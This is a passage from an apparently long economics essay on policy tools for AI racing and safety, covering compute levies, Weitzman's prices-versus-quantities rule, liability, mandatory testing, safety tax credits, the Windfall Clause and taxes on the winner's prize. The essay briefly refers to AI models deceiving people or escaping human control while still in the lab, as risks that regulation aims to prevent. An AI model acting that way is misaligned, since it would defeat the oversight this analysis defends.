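This appears to contradict the finding by Armstrong and his co-authors that information makes races more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so they can use information to decide how much risk to take but cannot respond afterwards. Real labs revise their plans all the time, which makes the newer models more realistic on this point. However, both of those models have only two firms, and trust is harder to build and cheating harder to detect among many developers in several countries.

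Publishing research findings is a stronger measure than revealing progress. In Gan's model, labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the pace of the common rule, even with no limit on their speed. No lab can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also moves everyone's frontier, so each bears the full danger it adds. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign rivals would read the rest. The model also covers only the danger of AI escaping human control, and leaves out people who might misuse what the labs publish.

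### Making computing power more expensive

A compute levy makes research more expensive for every developer. Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, quotes Korinek as saying that the idea had become "much more mainstream in the last three months". Much of the debate has been about jobs. Ostertag argues that governments should help workers adapt instead of slowing AI, since at most about 8 percent of jobs are at high risk of automation. That is a reasonable objection to a levy meant to protect jobs, but it doesn't address the risk of catastrophe.

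Gan does not model a levy, but the formula for arrival dates allows a rough estimate of the size needed to slow the takeoff. Suppose doubling the price of computing power halves the amount labs use for research. A levy of 100 percent would then stretch the takeoff from 18 months to 22. Stretching it to 30 months would take a levy of about 550 percent, and matching the common rule's 69 months would take roughly 80,000 percent. Nobody knows how labs would respond to the price, and a lab pursuing a large prize might cut its use by less than assumed here.

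Growth in computing power also weakens the levy's effect over time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. At that pace, a levy that halved a lab's computing power would set the lab back by six months, and its computing power would then grow as before unless the government kept raising the levy.

A levy could also make AI less safe, because safety research needs computing power too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their computing power between performance and safety. Leaving out constants, their assumptions are

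performance = (computing power for performance)^β

safety = (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ

Here α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more computing power, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe. If a developer multiplies both uses of computing power by m, performance changes by a factor of m^β and safety by a factor of m^(α − βθ). A levy makes m smaller than 1, so safety improves only if the exponent is negative, which requires

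θ > α/β

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold for θ is 1. Halving all computing power then reduces performance by 29 percent whatever θ is. But it multiplies the safety index (the odds of avoiding disaster) by 1.19 if θ is 1.5 and by 0.84 if θ is 0.5. A developer that starts with odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance of a safe outcome, would move to 83 percent in the first case and 77 percent in the second.

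This derivation assumes that developers cut both uses in the same proportion. Jensen and colleagues let two identical developers choose afresh at each price and found the same threshold. They solved the model numerically for many combinations of values, so the result is a robust pattern rather than a theorem. There is much less evidence on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance does. A government that introduced a levy could therefore be fairly sure that it would slow research but would have to guess whether it would improve or worsen safety.

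In their model, the government could instead subsidize most of the cost of computing power for one developer. With a large enough subsidy, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can stop chasing performance and spend its resources on safety. The probability of disaster can then fall as low as the government likes. A moderate subsidy may raise that probability, because the developer uses it to go faster while its rivals are still close.

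The result holds only if winning is the sole reward for performance. A developer that wanted powerful AI for its own sake would keep trying to improve performance. The government would also be paying to create a monopoly, whose rents it would then have to tax.

How well a levy targets racing depends on what it taxes. According to Epoch AI, frontier labs use a minority of the world's AI computing power, so a charge on all of it would fall mostly on companies that are not in the race. Faivre and Cen list this kind of mispricing as one drawback of taxing a proxy for harm, since the harm may vary with context while the tax does not. They also warn that companies may treat a tax as a fee to pay instead of a reason to change.

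A levy on research alone would be better aimed, and governments might be able to collect it using cloud companies' records. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position*, a position paper on taxing tokens, that large cloud companies already record how much computing power a customer uses and whether it is training a model or running one. They rate a tax on computing operations as easy to audit but a high risk to innovation, and prefer a tax on the tokens that AI services sell to consumers. A token tax would not suit a government that wants to slow research, because it falls on the use of finished models and leaves research untaxed. By reducing sales, it might even free some chips for research.

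### A levy or a limit?

If a government knew exactly how developers would respond, it could set a levy that produced the same slowdown as any given limit. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this equivalence fails under uncertainty, because a levy fixes the price of going faster but leaves the pace uncertain, while a limit fixes the pace at an uncertain cost.

Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, restates the resulting rule for pollution. A price works better than a limit when the benefit of each further cut changes more slowly than its cost, and worse when the benefit changes faster.

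Suppose a government expects a 12-month slowdown to be best and sets a levy or a limit to achieve it, but each month of delay turns out to cost developers 6 units more than the government expected. The slopes in the table show how much the benefit of an extra month falls, and its cost rises, with each month of delay.

| Slopes (invented numbers) | Slowdown under the levy | Slowdown under the limit | Best slowdown |
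|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit 4, cost 1 | 6 months | 12 months | 10.8 months |
| Benefit 1, cost 4 | 10.5 months | 12 months | 10.8 months |

When the benefit is steep, developers who face the levy slow down by only half the intended amount, just where the missing months matter most. When the cost is steep, the levy comes very close to the best result and the limit is a little too strict. With straight-line curves like these, the levy's expected advantage over the limit is

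variance of the cost error × (cost slope − benefit slope) / (2 × cost slope²)

and a negative result means that the limit is better.

Economists tend to prefer taxes for climate change because the damage depends on carbon built up over many decades. A few years' emissions add little to that stock, so the benefit curve is nearly flat. A fast AI takeoff would concentrate the danger in a much shorter period. In Gan's baseline, the last three months of an 18-month takeoff account for half of the capability progress and three-quarters of the danger.

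The benefit of another month's delay also falls steeply in that model, from 8.3 percent at the racing pace to 0.25 percent under the common rule, while the cost to the industry stays at 0.25 percent. Under Weitzman's rule, that favours a limit over a levy. But the cost is flat partly because Gan leaves out the cost to customers of waiting for better models, so the case for a limit is weaker than these figures imply. The case for a levy is stronger in calmer periods, when a year's progress adds little to the danger.

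Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, points out that Weitzman's result requires known probabilities for costs and damages, which nobody has for AI. A government that can't tell which curve is steeper could combine a price with a quantity limit, for example a levy on research and a ceiling that no developer may exceed at any price. Weitzman notes that a well-chosen combination does at least as well as either instrument alone, since each is a special case of it.

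*Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) reports that with several countries, the rule still applies to each one's own costs and benefits. But a country that counts only its own benefits is like a lab that counts only its own share of the danger, and it will set its levy too low or its limit too loose.

Levies and limits also require different measurements. For a levy, the government has to meter computing power and predict how developers will respond to the price. Gan's common rule needs no such prediction, but an inspector has to know what each lab's chips are doing, because labs use the same chips to serve customers, test safeguards and train stronger models. A lab could describe capability research as safety research. The inspector also has to check every lab, since one that advanced in secret would improve its odds of winning the prize.

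A limit on total computing power does not require classifying its uses, but labs can get around it more easily. If a lab used half its computing power for research and the government halved its total, the lab could raise the research share to 95 percent and do almost as much research as before. It would lose most of its revenue from customers. That loss would discourage a company that needs the money, but not necessarily one that expects to win a very large prize.

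*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes one proposal for such a limit, called Plan A. Countries would agree to cap their total production of computing power and robots, and would auction tradable permits. Companies would need a permit before building, which would make the cap harder to evade than a tax on existing equipment.

The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) recommends carbon trading as a model for this. The European Union issued too many permits after it launched its scheme in 2005, and their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 percent. An 18-month takeoff would leave little time for such a correction.

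Trading permits has a further drawback when the aim is to slow the leaders. It works well for carbon because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. When permits cover goods that are not perfect substitutes, fixed limits may work better than tradable ones, according to *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*. This probably applies to computing power, because in both of Fudenberg and Koh's models the danger depends only on the most advanced firm. If that firm bought permits from a rival that was far behind, total computing power would stay the same but the frontier would move faster. A fixed limit for each firm would prevent this.

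## Why do developers spend too little on safety, and which instruments raise it?

A slower race would give developers more time for safety work, but even without a race they would spend too little on it, for three reasons. Most of the harm from unsafe AI falls on outsiders, rivals can use safety findings they did not pay for, and a bankrupt company cannot pay for the damage from a catastrophe. Each of these causes calls for a different instrument.

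Suppose a filter against fake intimate images costs a developer 10 and prevents harm of 30, but only 4 of that harm would fall on the developer, as lost reputation. The developer has no financial reason to buy the filter. If courts make it compensate the victims, or the government charges it a corrective tax equal to the harm, the filter saves it 30 and is worth buying.

Liability does less to encourage safety research that other developers can copy. Suppose a project costs 10 and would show five developers how to avoid accidents, saving each 4 in damages. The project is worth 20 in total, but the developer that pays for it gains only 4, even if all five are fully liable for their accidents. A subsidy of just over 6 would make the project worthwhile for that developer, as would a royalty of just over 1.5 from each of its four rivals. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes compulsory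 licences at modest rates for this purpose. The government could also fund the research and publish the results.

Liability also fails when the damage would exceed the company's assets. Suppose a developer with assets of 500 runs a 1 percent risk of a disaster costing 10,000, and a safeguard that costs 10 would halve the risk. The safeguard prevents expected harm of 50, but the developer can't lose more than 500, so it saves only 2.5 by spending 10. Raising the damages would not help, because the developer couldn't pay them. The government has to act before the disaster, by testing the model, requiring the safeguard or making the developer buy insurance. Insurance may be hard to buy, however. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) notes that major insurers have tried to exclude AI from companies' policies.

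### What customers will pay for

Customers give developers some reason to invest in safety. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that build chatbots on one provider's language model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the loss. A safer model therefore saves the agency money, and the provider can charge more for it, even if nobody holds the provider responsible for accidents.

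The provider decides how much to spend on safety before it negotiates its fees, and then receives only part of what the agencies save. With a subscription fee, its share equals its bargaining power, φ. As long as the agencies do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that

provider's safety data / best amount for the industry = φ^(1/(1 − ρ))

where ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data transfers to the agencies' tasks. If both φ and ρ are 0.5, the provider uses only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. It invests even less if it charges by the token, because such fees raise the agencies' costs per sale and leave less profit to share.

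The agencies make up for some of this. In the model, each wants a certain level of safety and adds whatever the provider leaves out. If they want a level of 10 and the provider's training supplies 4, each agency adds 6. The chatbots reach the desired level, but every agency pays for training that the provider could have done once for all of them. The agencies would pay the provider to do more, but they negotiate separately, so they don't reach such a deal.

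If an auditor requires the provider to contribute 7 to safety, each agency cuts its own contribution to 3 and the safety level stays at 10. The rule saves the industry money but makes the chatbots no safer. To improve safety, the auditor would have to demand more than 10 from the provider or set a higher minimum for the finished chatbots.

For the same reason, which company should receive a subsidy depends on who does the training. While the agencies are still adding their own training, a modest subsidy to the provider mostly replaces their work, whereas a subsidy to the agencies raises the final level. Once the provider does all the training, it should receive the subsidy.

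| Instrument | Safety | Profit and adoption | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit against a minimum standard | Rises if the standard is above the level the market already provides | A moderate standard can raise industry profit, but a strict one may drive away users or the provider | Administration |
| Higher fines for accidents | Rises | Profits fall and adoption may slow | No subsidy to fund |
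| Subsidy for safety training | Rises if it goes to the right company | Profits rise | The subsidy itself |

None of these instruments lowers safety in Tsoy's model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, a 2025 paper by Laufer and colleagues, models one provider and one firm and finds that a weak rule can reduce investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to that paper's simpler cost function and its lack of competing firms and explicit bargaining. Both results are theoretical, so a government that introduces a mild standard should check whether companies respond by doing less on safety.

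Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. The customers' motive is also likely to be weakest for those risks. A travel agency loses business when its chatbot gives bad advice, but not when a stranger uses the same underlying model to plan a cyberattack.

### When a developer could not pay for the damage

Guerreiro and his co-authors study harms that reach everyone, including people who never use the product. In their model, each user gains u from a new algorithm and imposes an expected harm h on each of N households. The developer charges the user u. It either feels the harm as one household would (χ = 1) or doesn't feel it at all (χ = 0). It therefore releases the algorithm if

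u ≥ χh

whereas society would want it to do so only if

u ≥ (N + χ)h

Making the developer pay for all the harm to households closes this gap if the developer can always pay and agrees with the regulator about the risk. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator, it expects to pay too little and releases too readily.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the instruments compare. Suppose an AI model is worth 100 a year to its users, who pay exactly that for it. There is a 20 percent chance that the model is harmful, in which case a year of full use does 1,000 of harm. Nobody can tell in advance whether it is harmful, but a year's use by 1 percent of customers would reveal it. On average, releasing the model to everyone in the first year causes a net loss to society of 100, while the test causes a net loss of 1. The second year is then worth 80 on average, provided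 the model is withdrawn if it proves harmful.

| Arrangement | First year | Society's expected gain over two years |
|---|---|---|
| No liability and no regulation | Full release | −200 |
| Full liability, developer agrees the risk is 20% | Test | 79 |
| Full liability, developer believes the risk is 5% | Full release | −20 |
| Liability capped at the year's revenue | Full release | −20 |
| Approval without a test | No release | 0 |
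| Mandatory test, then approval | Test | 79 |

With capped liability, the developer keeps its revenue of 100 if the model is harmless and loses nothing if it isn't. It expects to earn 80 from a full release in the first year and 0.8 from a test. Full liability doesn't stop the optimistic developer either, because it expects to earn 50 from a full release after damages. Requiring approval without a test avoids the harm, but the regulator has to refuse a model that is probably harmless, since nobody has found out whether it is.

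The government could instead charge the developer in advance for the expected harm. In the example, the charge for a full release would be 200, which is more than the developer would earn, so it would decide against a full release. But because there is a cap on what it can pay, the developer would still test on too many people. Each 1 percent of customers brings in 1 of revenue and adds 2 of expected harm, but once the charge has taken all the revenue, adding more testers costs the developer nothing. The regulator would also have to adjust the charge for each developer's optimism, which it can't observe, so developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

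Mandatory testing avoids these problems because the regulator limits the number of users directly, without needing to know what the developer believes or what it could pay. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could achieve the same outcome by confiscating all revenue from a developer that picked the wrong number of testers, but such a tax is effectively a limit on that number.

Guerreiro and colleagues have changed their conclusions since their paper first appeared. In the 2023 version, they found that neither approval nor mandatory testing was enough, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome even when developers had limited liability. In a 2024 revision, they let the developer choose how novel to make its algorithm. Testing and approval then led to the right decisions about release, but developers could still build something too risky. The regulator could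 threaten to reject every design except the ideal one, but once a developer had built a different algorithm that still did more good than harm, the regulator would want to approve it.

The 2026 version finds that testing and approval together reach the best outcome, but it assumes the algorithm already exists and so leaves out the earlier problem of what developers decide to build. Liability can influence that decision, which is a good reason to keep some liability alongside the tests.

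The result also depends on being able to withdraw a product after a bad test. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with a copy can keep using it. When release is irreversible, the regulator's best option in this framework is to approve or forbid it on the evidence available beforehand. A test on customers also comes too late if a model escapes human control while still in the lab.

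Limited releases have precedents. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted sandboxes, schemes that let companies try products on a small number of customers, since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one in 2015. The European Union's AI Act also provides for sandboxes, while the United States relies more on lawsuits and enforcement after harm occurs. In April 2026 Anthropic chose to restrict the release of its Claude Mythos model to learn about its risks, under a programme called Project Glasswing. A developer that bears some of the harm may run such a test voluntarily, but in the 2026 economic model it does so less often, and on more people, than is best for society.

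### Penalties or rewards?

Tests and standards can stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, but they don't reward anyone for discovering better safeguards. A government can encourage that work by penalising unsafe conduct or rewarding safe conduct. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in a model of a technology race with a large benefit for the winner. Under some conditions, penalties slowed developers that ignored safety, but under others they reduced innovation through over-regulation. Rewards kept developers' choices safe in several scenarios, though they could also speed up development.

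A uniform penalty or reward may not influence every developer equally. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than those who were ahead. They were also more likely to keep choosing it after both competitors had done so. If companies behave similarly, a reward large enough to persuade the leader to develop safely may be too small to persuade a developer that is trying to catch up.

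Eyal-Cohen and Arbel offer the most detailed plan for rewards. They expect American politicians to reject rules that seem to handicap the country against China, and they argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable. They would create a tax credit for safety research, give incentives to customers who buy secure AI products, and recapture tax benefits from unsafe developers to fund public safety work.

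The research credit is modeled on the US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Those companies already had plenty of money, but the credit changed which projects they chose. Arbel hopes the research credit will similarly influence how research directors assign engineers. He points out that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured, but later left the team with 1 to 2 percent.

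The customer incentive would strengthen the motive in Tsoy's model. For example, a business might receive a 10 percent tax credit on each token it bought from a certified provider. Foreign developers would also have a reason to seek certification, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned their appliances to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. But someone has to write the certification standard, and Arbel would like it to cover resistance to deceptive behaviour and the ability to interpret a model's reasoning, which are much harder to measure than an appliance's electricity use. He suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year.

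In a review of a 2025 draft, the tax scholar Doron Narotzki describes the penalties in more detail. A developer whose product caused a serious safety failure would have to return its earlier tax benefits, and one that created preventable risks would pay a surcharge. Taking back the benefits is a weak deterrent on its own, because a developer that had received 25 in credits would lose 25 whether its model did 100 or 10,000 of harm, and a developer that had never claimed the credit would lose nothing. The surcharge could be much larger, but a company could not pay more than it had.

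### Would a credit buy more safety research?

Much AI research makes a model both safer and more useful. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, reduces accidents and makes the model easier to sell. Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks track general capability, so a developer can present ordinary progress as a gain in safety.

He replies that developers already have every reason to invest in capabilities, so elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy would be irrational. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that the credit would fund additional capability research, but it is less convincing on relabelling, which doesn't require a company to divert anything. If a developer reclassified 200 of its existing research spending as safety work, a 25 percent credit would pay it 50 for no additional safety research. The risk to its reputation would also be small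 if the work had some bearing on safety.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan includes attestation and audits to prevent this, but Narotzki doubts that tax authorities have the expertise to judge such claims. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes requiring developers to publish the research they claimed for, with redactions where necessary for security. This would let outside researchers see what the public had paid for. It would also direct the money to findings that rivals can use, which developers have the least reason to fund themselves. But the proposal covers eight broad areas of security and responsible development, so developers could still classify their work generously.

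A credit can also pay for genuine safety research that would have happened anyway. Suppose a developer already spends 100 a year on such research and raises this to 110 because of a 25 percent credit. The government pays 27.5 for 10 of extra research. Paying an outside researcher 10 to do the extra work would be cheaper.

ARI tries to limit this waste by requiring developers to spend more than they did the year before. If the credit applied only to the increase, it would cost the government 2.5 instead of 27.5. But this year's extra 10 would also raise next year's baseline by 10, so a developer that expected to claim again would lose 2.5 of next year's credit. The incentive for a one-off increase would almost disappear.

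Last year's spending is also a poor baseline for a fast-growing company. If a developer's research budget triples, its safety spending may rise from 100 to 300 without any encouragement, and the government would pay 50 for the increase. A better baseline would be the share of research spending that goes to safety, since this developer would then receive nothing. But this would make relabelling more rewarding, because reclassifying an existing project as safety research would raise the share immediately.

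Arbel's orphan-drug comparison obscures another problem with the credit. An ordinary tax credit reduces a company's tax bill, so it would do little for developers that are losing money unless the government paid it in cash. OpenAI and Anthropic were both losing money in the third quarter of 2026. Public grants avoid this problem, and they can go to universities and nonprofits that have no capability research to relabel as safety research. Developers would still have to do the work that requires access to their unreleased models.

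### How much safety spending is enough?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American policymakers place on saving a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the risk is spread over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year could be worthwhile.

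That figure assumes the money would remove the whole risk. By the same arithmetic, spending 1 percent of GDP a year would be worthwhile if it removed a fifth of a 1 percent risk. Jones's economic model supports spending at least 1 percent of GDP in most of the scenarios he considers, even if people today place no value on future generations. The crucial unknown is how much risk each extra dollar removes, because even a large danger doesn't justify a large research budget if nobody knows how to use the money well.

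Jones also compares AI risk with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, and many experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe over the next decade at least that high. The comparison shows how much a country may be willing to sacrifice, but the 4 percent was mostly lost output, not spending on research. The equivalent for AI would include the benefits people gave up if development slowed.

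One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year. That is almost three times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, so these two developers could not pay for it on their own. A programme of that size would need public money or contributions from many other companies, and training enough researchers to spend the money usefully would take years.

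Developers' current spending on safety is much harder to estimate. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's ratio of capability to safety investment implies that safety receives between a few tenths of a percent and 9 percent of the total. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to classify the labs' publications by title. But its data for Google DeepMind come from an index of papers, while those for OpenAI and Anthropic come from posts on company websites, so the labs' shares are not directly comparable. Publications are also a poor guide to budgets, because a developer has commercial reasons to publish its safety findings and keep its best capability research secret.

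## Can a single profit tax raise revenue, slow the race and improve safety?

A tax on AI developers' profits can raise revenue for public research on AI safety. It can slow the race by making victory less valuable, but only if it narrows the gap between what the winner keeps and what the other developers keep, which an ordinary profit tax doesn't do. A profit tax also gives developers little reason to spend more on safety unless the government links the rate to safety.

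### The case for one tax

Developers race partly because the winner can expect enormous profits. If the government takes some of those profits, developers have less to race for, and the government can spend the money on safety. *Capping AGI profits*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a government limit on what a company can earn from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The idea comes from OpenAI, which in 2019 capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to a nonprofit. Profits above the government's cap would pay for social programmes such as a basic income. The cap is also meant to discourage companies that develop AGI for profit.

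Government oversight of AI costs little by the industry's standards. Faivre and Cen report that the US standards agency NIST requested $73 million for its AI work in the 2027 fiscal year. A 1 percent tax on profits of $7.3 billion would cover that. Other industries already pay for their own supervision. American tobacco companies, for example, pay fees that help fund their regulator.

A tax also has political and practical advantages. Tax authorities already know how to collect and audit one, and companies employ people to calculate what they owe. In the United States, Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most regulation needs enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

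But the revenue doesn't automatically go to safety. Faivre and Cen point out that it may fund unrelated spending unless the law reserves it for a purpose, and that reserving it makes it harder to respond to changing needs. If the law reserves a fixed share for safety, the safety budget rises and falls with developers' profits instead of with the danger. If the government can set the safety budget separately from the tax rate, that budget is a second policy instrument.

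The tax revenue might also come too late. In Gan's model of the race, labs collect their payoff at the end of the takeoff period, after the danger has passed. To fund safety research during the takeoff, a government would have to borrow against the future tax or use other revenue.

### What happens if developers share the prize?

The best-known plan for sharing AI profits is a voluntary promise. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies commit themselves to donating part of any extremely large profits, before any of them has a serious chance of earning such profits. The share would depend on the size of a company's profits relative to the world economy:

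| Part of annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that earned $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would donate about $488 billion, or slightly less than 10 percent of its profit.

O'Keefe and his co-authors gave four main reasons for the clause: to help people who lose their jobs, reduce inequality, keep society stable and strengthen the norm of developing AI for the common good. Slowing a race was not one of them. They accepted that a tax might be better overall, but thought it would be easier to persuade a few companies than a political majority. A clause could also send money abroad more easily than most taxes.

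Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, examined whether such a clause would also make the race safer. They started from Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a developer leading by D in capability chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1, where e is the enmity between developers.

Suppose the winner gives up a fraction t of the prize, and let w measure how little developers value the use of the money. If w is 0, they value it as much as keeping the money themselves. If w is 1, they consider it as bad as a disaster. The winner's payoff, for each unit of safety, is now

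1 − tw

and a loser's payoff is

(1 − t)(1 − e) + t(1 − w)

The loser gets some value from what the winner keeps and some from what the winner gives away. Only the ratio of these payoffs affects the leader's choice of safety, and sharing changes that ratio exactly as if enmity had fallen to

e × (1 − t)/(1 − tw)

Without a clause, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8 has safety of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the winner gives up half the prize and w is 0.2, effective enmity falls to 0.44 and safety rises to 0.45. If w is 0.5, safety rises only to about 0.38. If w is 1, safety stays at 0.25, because sharing halves the loser's payoff as well as the winner's.

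The share also has to be large. The donation of just under 10 percent in O'Keefe and colleagues' example would raise safety only from 0.25 to 0.27, even with w at 0.2. Complete safety would require a share of 79 percent.

Developers may gain from such an arrangement. With half the prize shared and w at 0.2, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.405, because the lower chance of disaster outweighs the share it gives away. Bova and colleagues found that companies usually have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. A tax doesn't need their consent, but a developer that expects to benefit has less reason to lobby against it or move abroad.

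The effect on the race depends on who controls the money. In *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* (2023), the forum writer Larks objects that the winner's chief executive would probably decide how to spend it. Without a clause, a chief executive who owns 10 percent of a company receives 10 percent of its profits. If the company gives away half its profits, they receive only 5 percent but may direct the donated half to causes they favour. Winning could then be more attractive than it was without the clause, and losing to a political opponent would be worse.

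Under the payoffs above, this could make the race more dangerous. If the winner values its own donations at w = 0.2 but the losers regard them as w = 1, sharing half the prize lowers safety from 0.25 to 0.225. Larks suggests that all the companies agree on the same beneficiaries in advance.

A tax solves this problem because the legislature decides how to spend the money, no matter which developer wins. However, developers may care less about general government spending than about causes they chose, which would raise w and weaken the tax's effect on the race. If they considered the revenue wasted, the tax would have no effect in this model. Reserving the revenue for something all developers value, such as safety research, might help.

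The model can't show whether a tax would raise safety spending where there is no race. In the model, developers neglect safety only to go faster, so anything that weakens their rivalry also makes them safer. A developer with no rival may still neglect safety because the harm falls on others, and sharing its profits would not change that.

### Which part of the profit does the tax reach?

Gan's model keeps the prize separate from the rest of a lab's value. Each lab has an ordinary value of B if no catastrophe occurs, and the winner also gets a prize of Π. With N labs, the prize's share of everything at stake is

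p = Π/(Π + NB)

The baseline has three labs and a prize worth three times B. If B is 1, the prize is 3 and its share is 3/(3 + 3), or 0.5.

A larger share raises the hurdle for accepting another month of delay, Nr + k(N − 1)p, and so makes the labs go faster.

Gan reports results for several prize shares but does not discuss taxes, so the tax rates below are an application of the model, not findings of the paper.

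Suppose the government taxes everything at two-thirds. The prize falls from 3 to 1 and each lab's ordinary value from 1 to one-third, so the prize's share is 1/(1 + 1), still 0.5, and the labs go as fast as before. The tax reduces what a lab gains by winning and what it would lose in a catastrophe by the same proportion, so the lab will accept as much risk as before to improve its chance of winning.

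If the two-thirds tax applies only to the prize, the prize drops to 1 while the ordinary values stay at 1 each. The share is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25.

| What the two-thirds tax falls on | Prize share | Hurdle, % a month | Research, % of computing power | Probability of catastrophe, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50 | 75 |
| Only the prize | 0.25 | 4.5 | 8.4 | 48.7 |
| Only ordinary value | 0.75 | 12.0 | 95 | 81.4 |

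The tax on the prize would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to about 29. The tax on ordinary value would make the race worse, because a losing lab would have less to fall back on. No government would design such a tax deliberately, but it might end up with one. The winner would have the most valuable software and know-how, so it might be best able to shift its profits to a low-tax country. A tax that the winner avoided but the other developers paid would increase the prize's share.

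In this model, a tax on the prize can both raise revenue and slow the race. It collects 2 if no catastrophe occurs. A one-third tax on everything would also collect 2 in that case, but it leaves the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent, so expected revenue is only 0.5. Under the prize tax, the industry survives about twice as often, so expected revenue is about 1.

A single tax rate gives only one combination of revenue and pace. Even a 100 percent tax on the prize would leave the probability of catastrophe at 11.8 percent, compared with 5.8 percent under a common rule, because each lab would still ignore the danger it creates for the others. No tax on profit would fix that, since that danger doesn't appear in the lab's accounts.

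### Could a real tax single out the prize?

Tax returns do not report the prize separately, but the government could approximate a tax on the prize by taxing only profits above a threshold. In Gan's baseline, the winner ends up with 4, which is its ordinary value plus the prize, and each loser ends up with 1. The table applies a two-thirds tax to the amount each lab has above the threshold.

| Threshold | Winner keeps | Each loser keeps | Prize share after tax |
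|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 1 | 0.36 |

The tax slows the labs most when the threshold equals what a loser earns. A lower threshold also taxes the losers' ordinary earnings, while a higher one leaves part of the prize untaxed. Any of these positive thresholds works better than a flat tax, so a government with only a rough idea of the right figure could still slow the race somewhat.

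Real developers differ greatly, unlike the identical labs in the model. Google's large advertising business would put its profit above almost any fixed threshold even if it lost the AI race, while OpenAI might exceed the threshold only by winning. A threshold based on the return on capital would treat large and small companies more equally, but a winner could then exempt more of its profit by building more data centres.

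The government could instead tax only profits from AI. Faivre and Cen mention requiring companies to put their AI activities in a separate subsidiary. Google, for example, would then have to set the price its search business pays that subsidiary to use its models. A low price would keep profit in the search business, where the tax wouldn't apply.

A tax on the prize also conflicts with the principle of taxing only rents, because part of a winner's profit is compensation for risk. In the earlier example, a project costs 100 and has a 25 percent chance of returning 600. A two-thirds tax on the winner's profit, with no refund for failure, would leave a successful developer with 267 of the 600. The expected return would then be only 67, less than the project's cost, so the developer would not start it.

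Discouraging projects like this could slow the race by reducing the number of competitors. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two reduces the share of computing power devoted to research from 50 percent to 11 percent, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 53 percent. But two developers would face less competition for customers than three and could charge higher prices, increasing the rents the government wanted to tax.

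O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies always to have some reason to earn more, partly to make them less tempted to evade the clause. A prize tax needs to leave them that reason too. At a rate close to 100 percent, a company would gain almost nothing from reporting an extra dollar of profit and a great deal from hiding it.

### Why does a neutral tax leave the mix of spending alone?

A cash-flow tax treats all spending alike, so it doesn't favour safety over capability research. Suppose a developer can spend 10 on either a capability project that would bring in 15 or a safety project that would bring in 12 by attracting cautious customers. Without the tax, it chooses the capability project. Under a 40 percent tax with full deductions, each project costs it 6 after tax. The capability project brings in 9 and the safety project 7.2, so the developer makes the same choice.

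Neutrality is an advantage when the government wants only revenue, but it also preserves every existing bad incentive. The filter against fake intimate images, for example, costs a developer 10 but prevents only 4 in reputational losses. If the developer can deduct both the cost and the losses, a 40 percent tax lowers the after-tax cost to 6 and the benefit to 2.4, so the developer still doesn't buy the filter.

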